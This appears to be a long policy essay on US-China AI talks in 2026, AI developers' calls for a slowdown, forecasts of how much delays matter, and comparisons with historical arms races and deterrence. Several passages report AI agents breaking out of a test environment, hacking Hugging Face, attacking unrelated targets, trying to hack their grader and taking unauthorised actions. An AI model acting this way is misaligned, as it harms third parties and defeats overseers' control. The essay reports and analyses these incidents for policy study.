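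Most of the evidence for a contest over superiority comes from companies. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out that Moonshot has the same goal, and that other Chinese laboratories have told investors about plans for self-improving AI. He thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers that can reuse American work on safety and security.

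Most of the evidence for wide use comes from the Chinese government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes "AI+", which combines AI with manufacturing, research and other fields, as China's biggest AI policy of recent years. The government published the plan in August 2025 and aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces this approach to Deng Xiaoping, who made science and technology the driver of economic development after 1978. He argues that talk of an AI "race" hides how different China's relationship with the technology is.

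These readings are compatible, since Liang can pursue AGI while ministries promote AI in factories. China's shortage of chips also makes the government's preferences hard to infer, because a country that cannot train as many large models as its rival has good reason to emphasise using AI, whatever its leaders believe about AGI. Practitioners told the Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese developers still trained frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad.

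China's spending suggests, though not conclusively, that it is planning for a longer competition. In January 2025, more than a year before Mythos, Chinese state investors set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion, for the AI industry. American companies were spending far more on data centres. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the others would probably want every good chip it could get now. But China may also fear depending on a supplier that Washington controls.

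Bessent has said that losing the AI race to China would be decisive, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. Sheehan doubts that AI can give a country this kind of decisive strategic advantage and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's industry. Talks resumed two years later:

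| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue between governments |
| 20 September | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York | Discussion of AI during trade talks |
| 24–26 September | Trump and Xi in Washington | A named dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Bessent announces an understanding on military AI |

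In May, Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. According to a Reuters report summarised by Quartz, China was still deciding in July which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political discussions. The two countries' chief trade negotiators nevertheless led the New York meeting, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained a single sentence about AI.

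The U.S. and Chinese governments both put their September agreement in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word. The agreement sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses the term "AI".

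A channel could be useful even between rivals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to inform Beijing when an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face.

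A stronger agreement would need a way to check compliance. Inspectors might have to examine a model's weights, code and training data, and Chinese experts fear that American inspectors would use this access to spy. The Soviet Union and the United States failed to solve much the same problem in the 1946 talks on the Baruch Plan.

The evidence for the November understanding is weaker than for the September one. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI. On AI, it reports only Xi's view that the two countries should guard against its risks and keep it under human control. Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

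Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would seem to rule out a drone that chooses its own target. He later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would allow such drones once a person had ordered the attack. This narrower version would hardly affect the Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

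### Did Mythos restart the talks?

The timing suggests that Mythos helped put AI on the agenda of the US-China summit. Trump's administration had shown little interest in AI safety talks with China and had concentrated on chips. On 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a US Treasury official said that the summit would cover AI. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent, in Beijing, described a plan to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Mythos had made this danger much easier to imagine. If China soon published a similar model, American limits on access would do little to keep such abilities from criminals.

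Trump and Xi's May meeting arose from trade diplomacy, however, and would have happened without Mythos. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* attributes Beijing's approach mainly to wanting to extend a truce in the trade war and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Chinese experts had also asked for AI talks before Mythos. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for them in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

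Mythos therefore explains the American change of mind better than the Chinese one. It probably led the White House, which had neglected AI safety, to see it as worth raising at a summit that was happening anyway. By September there were other reasons to talk, including the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents and warnings from American developers. So far the result is a small organisational change, and the wider rivalry continues. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

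### A slowdown as containment

In September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, responded with an article that the Russian state news agency Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that American companies wanted to stop competitors from closing the gap. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought they needed an excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering" and confrontation in more general terms.

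Amodei gave his critics some evidence by combining his appeal with requests for stricter chip controls and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. On 8 September the NSA (2026) and two other American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. If both countries slowed down while the measures Amodei requested held China back, the United States could keep its lead.

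But if only American companies slowed down, China would catch up. Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because of it. The charge of containment therefore fits the chip controls much better than the slowdown. The Global Times also accuses Johnson and other officials who want to keep going of containment, so it is hard to see what American policy could refute the charge. Ma did make one testable prediction, that no company would actually slow down.

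## The developers' call to slow down, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down. By that night the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Rogue AI agents and the growing speed of AI-assisted research contributed more to their concern than the release of Mythos in April. Anthropic later took several costly steps. The best known is a six-week delay in training its next model, which forecasters estimate will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

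### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

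According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from stopping then. Now they could study such behaviour directly, and he thought an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe.

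Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators, from groups such as the nonprofit METR, who would get roughly the same access as a developer's employees. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to admit them whether or not other developers did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible of these agreements and a speed limit on self-improving AI was among the hardest.

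He also said the slowdown should not end the United States' lead in AI. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. American companies could therefore slow down alone for a year at most without losing their lead, and he wanted a year or two. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with China or the stricter chip controls he was also requesting.

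### Agreement by nightfall

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators, but added only that he would have more to share soon. Musk replied "Dario is right" without committing SpaceXAI to anything. Berkowitz notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His response left open which limits, if any, Google would accept.

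According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that fast development requires. President Trump was not receptive either. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

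### A summer of warnings

Anthropic had said on 4 June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

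Both companies also paused some of their own training. OpenAI did so for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, as Kahn (2026) reported in August, and slowed development of a new model, Astra, because of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of them.

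The subject reached a much wider public in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Berkowitz describes a surge of public and congressional outrage that week, less than eight weeks before the midterm elections.

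### Evidence, politics or money?

The order of events suggests that new evidence changed the companies' position. They paused training weeks before Coxon resigned, even though an idle training run is expensive. METR later supported part of Amodei's case. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing the company's staff, METR's researchers estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought much of the speedup came from AI's help.

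Amodei did not include Mythos Preview's April release in his two reasons, although the model's skill at writing exploits probably made the idea of a rogue swarm more frightening.

Fear of regulation explains the timing of the essay better than its contents. The same day, Anthropic's policy chief asked for a law that would let the government block the company's models, which a company trying to head off strict laws would be unlikely to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that in November Amodei also opposed any broad ban on state AI laws and wrote that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic may still have hoped to shape a law that it expected Congress to pass anyway.

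Commercial advantage is a more plausible explanation. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down equally, because its rivals lose the chance to overtake it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

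But this explanation does not account for Altman's agreement. His company was trying to catch up, so he should have objected to a general slowdown, though he gave up little by agreeing as long as nobody had to act first. The explanation also fits poorly with the steps Anthropic took alone in November. Self-interest probably helps explain why Amodei wanted rules that would bind all his competitors, but the summer's incidents better explain why he wanted to slow down at all.

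### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted to discipline the companies through product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them, rather than through a government agency that approves models. In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences.

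The challenge was fair, since no law prevented either company from slowing down by itself. The July statement contains the usual reply, that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If one does, its rivals may reach the dangerous abilities first.

On liability, Amodei replied in November that companies should face both regulation and lawsuits, because neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but thinks it gives companies the wrong incentives if nothing else restrains them. For example, the disaster Amodei described would cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, which in August was on course for annual revenue of $65 billion, would struggle to pay for that, and the lawsuits would come only after the damage was done. The European Union's strict liability rules, a version of Sacks's idea, start on 9 December.

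### What the companies did

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit gave the companies a reason to avoid joint limits, but not to avoid acting separately. Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

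OpenAI also said in September that it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. This delayed raising a large amount of money but did not in itself slow the development of any model. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Karpf thought Anthropic was outcompeting OpenAI, which would have made it a bad time to seek investors.

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, the largest on record, and raised $81 billion. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model, submit to tests and admit evaluators. It would also let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for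 their abilities.

The company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model absorbs vast quantities of data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other steps:

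- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

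Outside evaluators had also begun work at the company. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), argued that readers who looked only at the training delay missed these other burdens. He has a point, because restarting a training run is much easier for a company than reassigning its best researchers.

Together the measures amount to a change of strategy, if Anthropic keeps to them when doing so loses it customers. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors, at least, did not seem to consider it a serious sacrifice.

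### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group used this model to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

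The figure is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff, helped by its existing models, can keep looking for better methods until January, and the new run can use any they find, which recovers much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies again to every new model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

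| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Even the longer wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the one they were waiting for.

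Others have criticised the 14-day wait without using a computer model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

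The estimates are uncertain because they are medians from wide ranges and depend on assumptions about AI research that nobody has yet been able to test. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. More importantly, the model measures time, not safety. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have without it.

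Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers may well wait six weeks longer for the next model, but if the research hardly slows, Anthropic gives up less than six weeks of its lead. The Chinese analyst Ma Jihua had predicted that no company would actually slow down, which was nearly right if, as Lifland estimates, the slowdown amounts to only a few days.

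This dispute stems from different estimates of how long it will take to learn to build very powerful AI safely. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work would help greatly, and he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

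### OpenAI's proposal and Google's Gemini

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pretraining, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity falls as models improve, and developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had become measurably better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the limits would restrain every company that joined, but they remain a proposal.

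Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, though less than some other measures. A company could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly on ordinary text. Pachocki himself acknowledged that the limits would not cover advances made after pretraining and that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

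On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind publicly credited a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models to self-improvement, the kind of progress that Amodei wanted to restrain.

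## What the cases share, and where the military analogies fail

Governments that responded to a capability shock usually allocated money or set up an office within about a year, but took from 22 months to 22 years to adopt new military doctrine. AI companies have changed strategy within months, and once on the same day. The intervals below run from each demonstration to the first dated response at each level.

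| Demonstration | Who responded | New money | New organisation | New doctrine or strategy | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Dreadnought, December 1906 | Germany | Before the ship joined the fleet | None | None | Battleship law of 1900 |
| US Army's sinking of the Ostfriesland, July 1921 | US Navy | None traceable to it | 9 days before | 22 years | Pearl Harbor |
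| US bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Soviet Union | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 to 10 years | Stalin's death (for doctrine) |
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | United States | 5 months (hydrogen bomb), 13 months (rearmament) | None | 4 years | Korean War |
| Soviet Sputnik, October 1957 | United States | 11 months (education act) | 4 months (ARPA) | None | Plans older than the launch |
| US-led victory in the Gulf, February 1991 | China | Unclear | 7 years, almost 25 for joint commands | 22 months, 8 years for manuals | Taiwan |
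| DeepMind's AlphaGo, March 2016 | China | 11 months | None | 16 months (national plan), 4 years (military textbook) | Industrial plans from 2015 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google | 3 weeks (staff moved) | Under 5 months | About 4 months | Cost of training |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | OpenAI | None | None | About 7 months, in part | Competition from Meta |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Same day (credits for defenders) | None | Same day | Shortage of computing power |
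| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | US government | None | 3 months (clearinghouse) | Unclear (order after 8 weeks) | Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic (for the June ban) |
| Rogue AI agents, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Under 6 months (staff moved) | Under 6 months (outside evaluators) | Under 6 months | Commercial advantage |

China did not follow the usual order after the Gulf War. It adopted its new doctrine more than two decades before it created the joint commands, which took authority away from the ground forces. Changes seem to be slowest when they make powerful people lose their positions, whether they are classed as doctrine or as organisation. At a company, a few executives set the release rules, which is probably why Google and Anthropic could change theirs so fast.

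States also tended to change their doctrine only after a second event. Soviet officers revised theirs after Stalin died, and the US Navy did so after Pearl Harbor. Eisenhower's New Look followed a war and an election, and China's guideline followed Deng's victory over his opponents in the party.

Quick responses usually relied on earlier preparation. The Soviet atomic project was almost three years old when Stalin signed his decree, and OpenAI had launched its access programme two months before Mythos. The best counter-examples are Google's reaction to ChatGPT and the White House order of June 2026, since both reversed an earlier policy.

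The intervals are rougher than they look. Counting the Navy's interval from the dive-bombing exercise of October 1926 instead of the sinking of the Ostfriesland would shrink it from 22 years to less than 17. These are also the famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often shocks lead to change. Mythos is only eight months old, and eight months after the Gulf War ceasefire, China had ordered studies but had no new guideline.

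### Private owners and uncertain measurements

States ordered all the weapons in these cases, but companies built the AI systems, and Mythos came out of one company's product plans. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* that earlier hacking tools of comparable power came from intelligence agencies. When NSA tools leaked in 2017, other people turned them into WannaCry and NotPetya, attacks that did about $10 billion of damage, but the NSA had at least nominally been accountable for the tools.

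A government may therefore learn about a new capability only when a company chooses to mention it, and may lack the experts to assess the capability. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing office, at $10 million, less than a leading developer pays one senior researcher. The comparison with state-owned weapons still holds in one respect, because the US government can overrule an American company that owns a model, though other governments cannot. A single letter from the Commerce Department was enough to get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off.

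Measurement is also harder with AI. James Lewis writes for CEPA, a Washington research institute, that in earlier arms races anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Those counts were sometimes wrong. The dreadnought scare of 1909 and the missile gap both rested on greatly exaggerated numbers, but evidence from dockyards and satellite photographs eventually settled the disputes. A test of an AI model shows only what the model did with a certain amount of computing power and a certain set of instructions. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising when the British institute reached its computing limit.

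Spies can count chips and data centres, but much of a model's ability comes from better algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data, which don't show up in satellite images. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek's R1, which American officials said surprised them even though they had been watching China's chip supply.

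### Copies, speed and a head start for defenders

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off every user within hours. A navy could not do that to a ship it had sold abroad. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses that control.

Spies stole nuclear secrets too, but a stolen design was not enough to build a bomb. Even with Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union needed uranium and hundreds of thousands of workers. As *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out, fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

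Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because nobody can run a large model without them. Niall Ferguson expects attackers with an open copy of a model like Mythos to have less computing power for running it than the American original has. Chips are harder to detect than uranium, though, because they give off no radiation.

The pace of AI development creates a different problem for military planners. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes defence planning as the task of keeping the pace of weapons programmes matched to the pace of science. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late this century. Even a modest change to a warhead takes about ten years.

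In some fields, AI has already brought progress much faster than past trends suggested. Between 1994 and 2016, computer predictions of the shapes of the most complex proteins improved from about 14 per cent accuracy to 32 per cent. At that rate, they would have taken until the 2070s to match the results that DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

Doctrine written in general terms can stay useful as AI models change. In 1993, China directed the PLA to prepare for "high-technology conditions" in general, and that guideline was still usable after the technology had changed. An army could plan in similarly general terms for enemies who find software flaws quickly. Rules about how far to trust a particular kind of AI agent would go out of date much sooner, because developers release new models every few months.

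An atomic bomb could not protect a city against another atomic bomb, but the same AI model that finds a flaw for an attacker can help a defender fix it first. Krishnan, who calls Mythos "Anthropic's nuclear moment", doubts that this help is enough. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them. Some repairs are also hard to make, since a hospital can't simply update a pacemaker inside a patient and a power company won't shut down a reactor for every bug.

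The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws in November suggests that repairs were as slow as he predicted. But a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers get a similar model. The American atomic monopoly gave cities no such lasting protection.

### A general tool that may disobey

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars mostly agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, but they accept that there could be one in its military applications.

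Nuclear fission also had civilian uses. Niall Ferguson counts about 12,300 warheads in the world today and only 436 working reactors, and takes this as a warning about what people do with powerful discoveries. Fission was used in weapons first, whereas hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before any army had worked out what to do with the models behind them. Controls on AI therefore do more harm to civilian business. When the United States and Britain stopped building battleships in 1922, their shipyards' ordinary customers lost nothing, but the June ban on Fable 5 cut off companies that had built products on it. Civilian sales also pay for the next model, so a government that restricts sales for military reasons may weaken the developer it depends on.

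In all the military cases, people assume that a weapon stays on its owner's side. The nearest exception is a mutiny, where the crew rebels rather than the ship itself. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own system attacked a company that OpenAI had no quarrel with. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control would have different motives from a state and might be impossible to deter.

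Britain was plainly better off for finishing Dreadnought first, at least for a while. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast with AI is not clearly good even for the one who does it. A winner that can't control the system may be worse off than if it had lost, which undermines the usual reason for racing.

The damage from such incidents has been small so far and the developers have regained control, so this is still mostly an argument about future systems. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both already paused training because of what their own models had done, and no battleship changed its builders' behaviour in that way.

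### Another atomic monopoly?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz defends the analogies, although she accepts most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The nuclear age provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, a record of what failed, and proof that statesmen once took very ambitious proposals seriously. This history can be useful even if AI is not like a bomb, but people need to remember which parts of it they are borrowing, and some of the best-known arguments are weak on this point.

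Niall Ferguson thinks the world has entered a period like the one between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Writing in June 2026, he estimated that the United States would have Mythos and GPT-5.5 for at least six months before China had anything similar. Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an American cyberattack in the meantime and decide to act first. Without invading Taiwan, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports, dare Washington to object, and eventually gain control of TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

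He therefore wants arms control now. The United States and China would use their joint lead to stop models like Mythos from spreading, and American companies would agree to stop releasing ever stronger models to the public. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits in the first Cold War until it had caught up, but that China should want them sooner because being behind leaves it exposed.

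But Stalin was also behind and exposed in 1946, and he responded by rejecting inspection and building a bomb. One of the works Hatz reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The treaty that later limited the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. China has similar grounds for suspicion today. Niall Ferguson himself quotes an Anthropic statement of May 2026 that urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". China went further than Stalin in September by agreeing to talks and a channel for incidents, but neither limits any model.

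Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film director, takes almost the opposite view of arms control. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argues that AI is reordering military power and that governments can do little to stop it. Ukraine uses between 10,000 and 20,000 drones a day, and drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. People cannot direct that many weapons or react fast enough to an attack by thousands of them, so AI will take over more of the work. He expects power to depend on drone production capacity, AI and the computers to run it, battlefield data for training, and a government's ability to overcome the interests that defend older weapons.

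Charles Ferguson thinks a treaty would fail because software and training data are easy to hide or falsify. He adds that inspectors would learn things that helped their own side's hackers. This is a good objection to Niall Ferguson's plan, but it proves less than Charles Ferguson claims. Another study in Hatz's review, by Baker, finds that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Charles Ferguson also says that such agreements need universal compliance, but the Cold War treaties limited two arsenals without it.

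His evidence is weaker on frontier models than on drones, many of which rely on much smaller models. He also discloses stakes in six AI venture funds and shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. A pause in AI development, which he calls unwise, could cost him money.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

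Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way round its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals could not trust its promises, so they would have good reason to wreck the project first, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with strikes on data centres, which are too big and too hot to hide easily. If every state knows this, none should race to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and gradually add inspections.

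Critics often object that MAIM lacks what made MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it acts beforehand, so MAIM requires neither weapons that can survive a first strike nor proof of who did what.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised a better objection. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods. Their reply is fair, but it describes a way to slow a race, which is less than deterrence is normally expected to achieve.

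*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MAIM also needs developers' security to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and break into it. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

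The hardest problem is knowing when to act. A government loses if it misses a breakthrough, but it may start a war if it mistakes an ordinary data centre for a secret project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this uncertainty with the clear red line of a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw their line at fully autonomous AI research, and they argue that a vague line can still deter. For example, nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how the US government would respond.

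Events in 2026 make this answer less convincing. AI has taken over research at the leading developers gradually, and METR needed Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how much faster the company was moving. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgment from outside, then decide whether to order a bombing. Google publicly credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities in November, and there was no obvious moment when a rival could have declared the line crossed.

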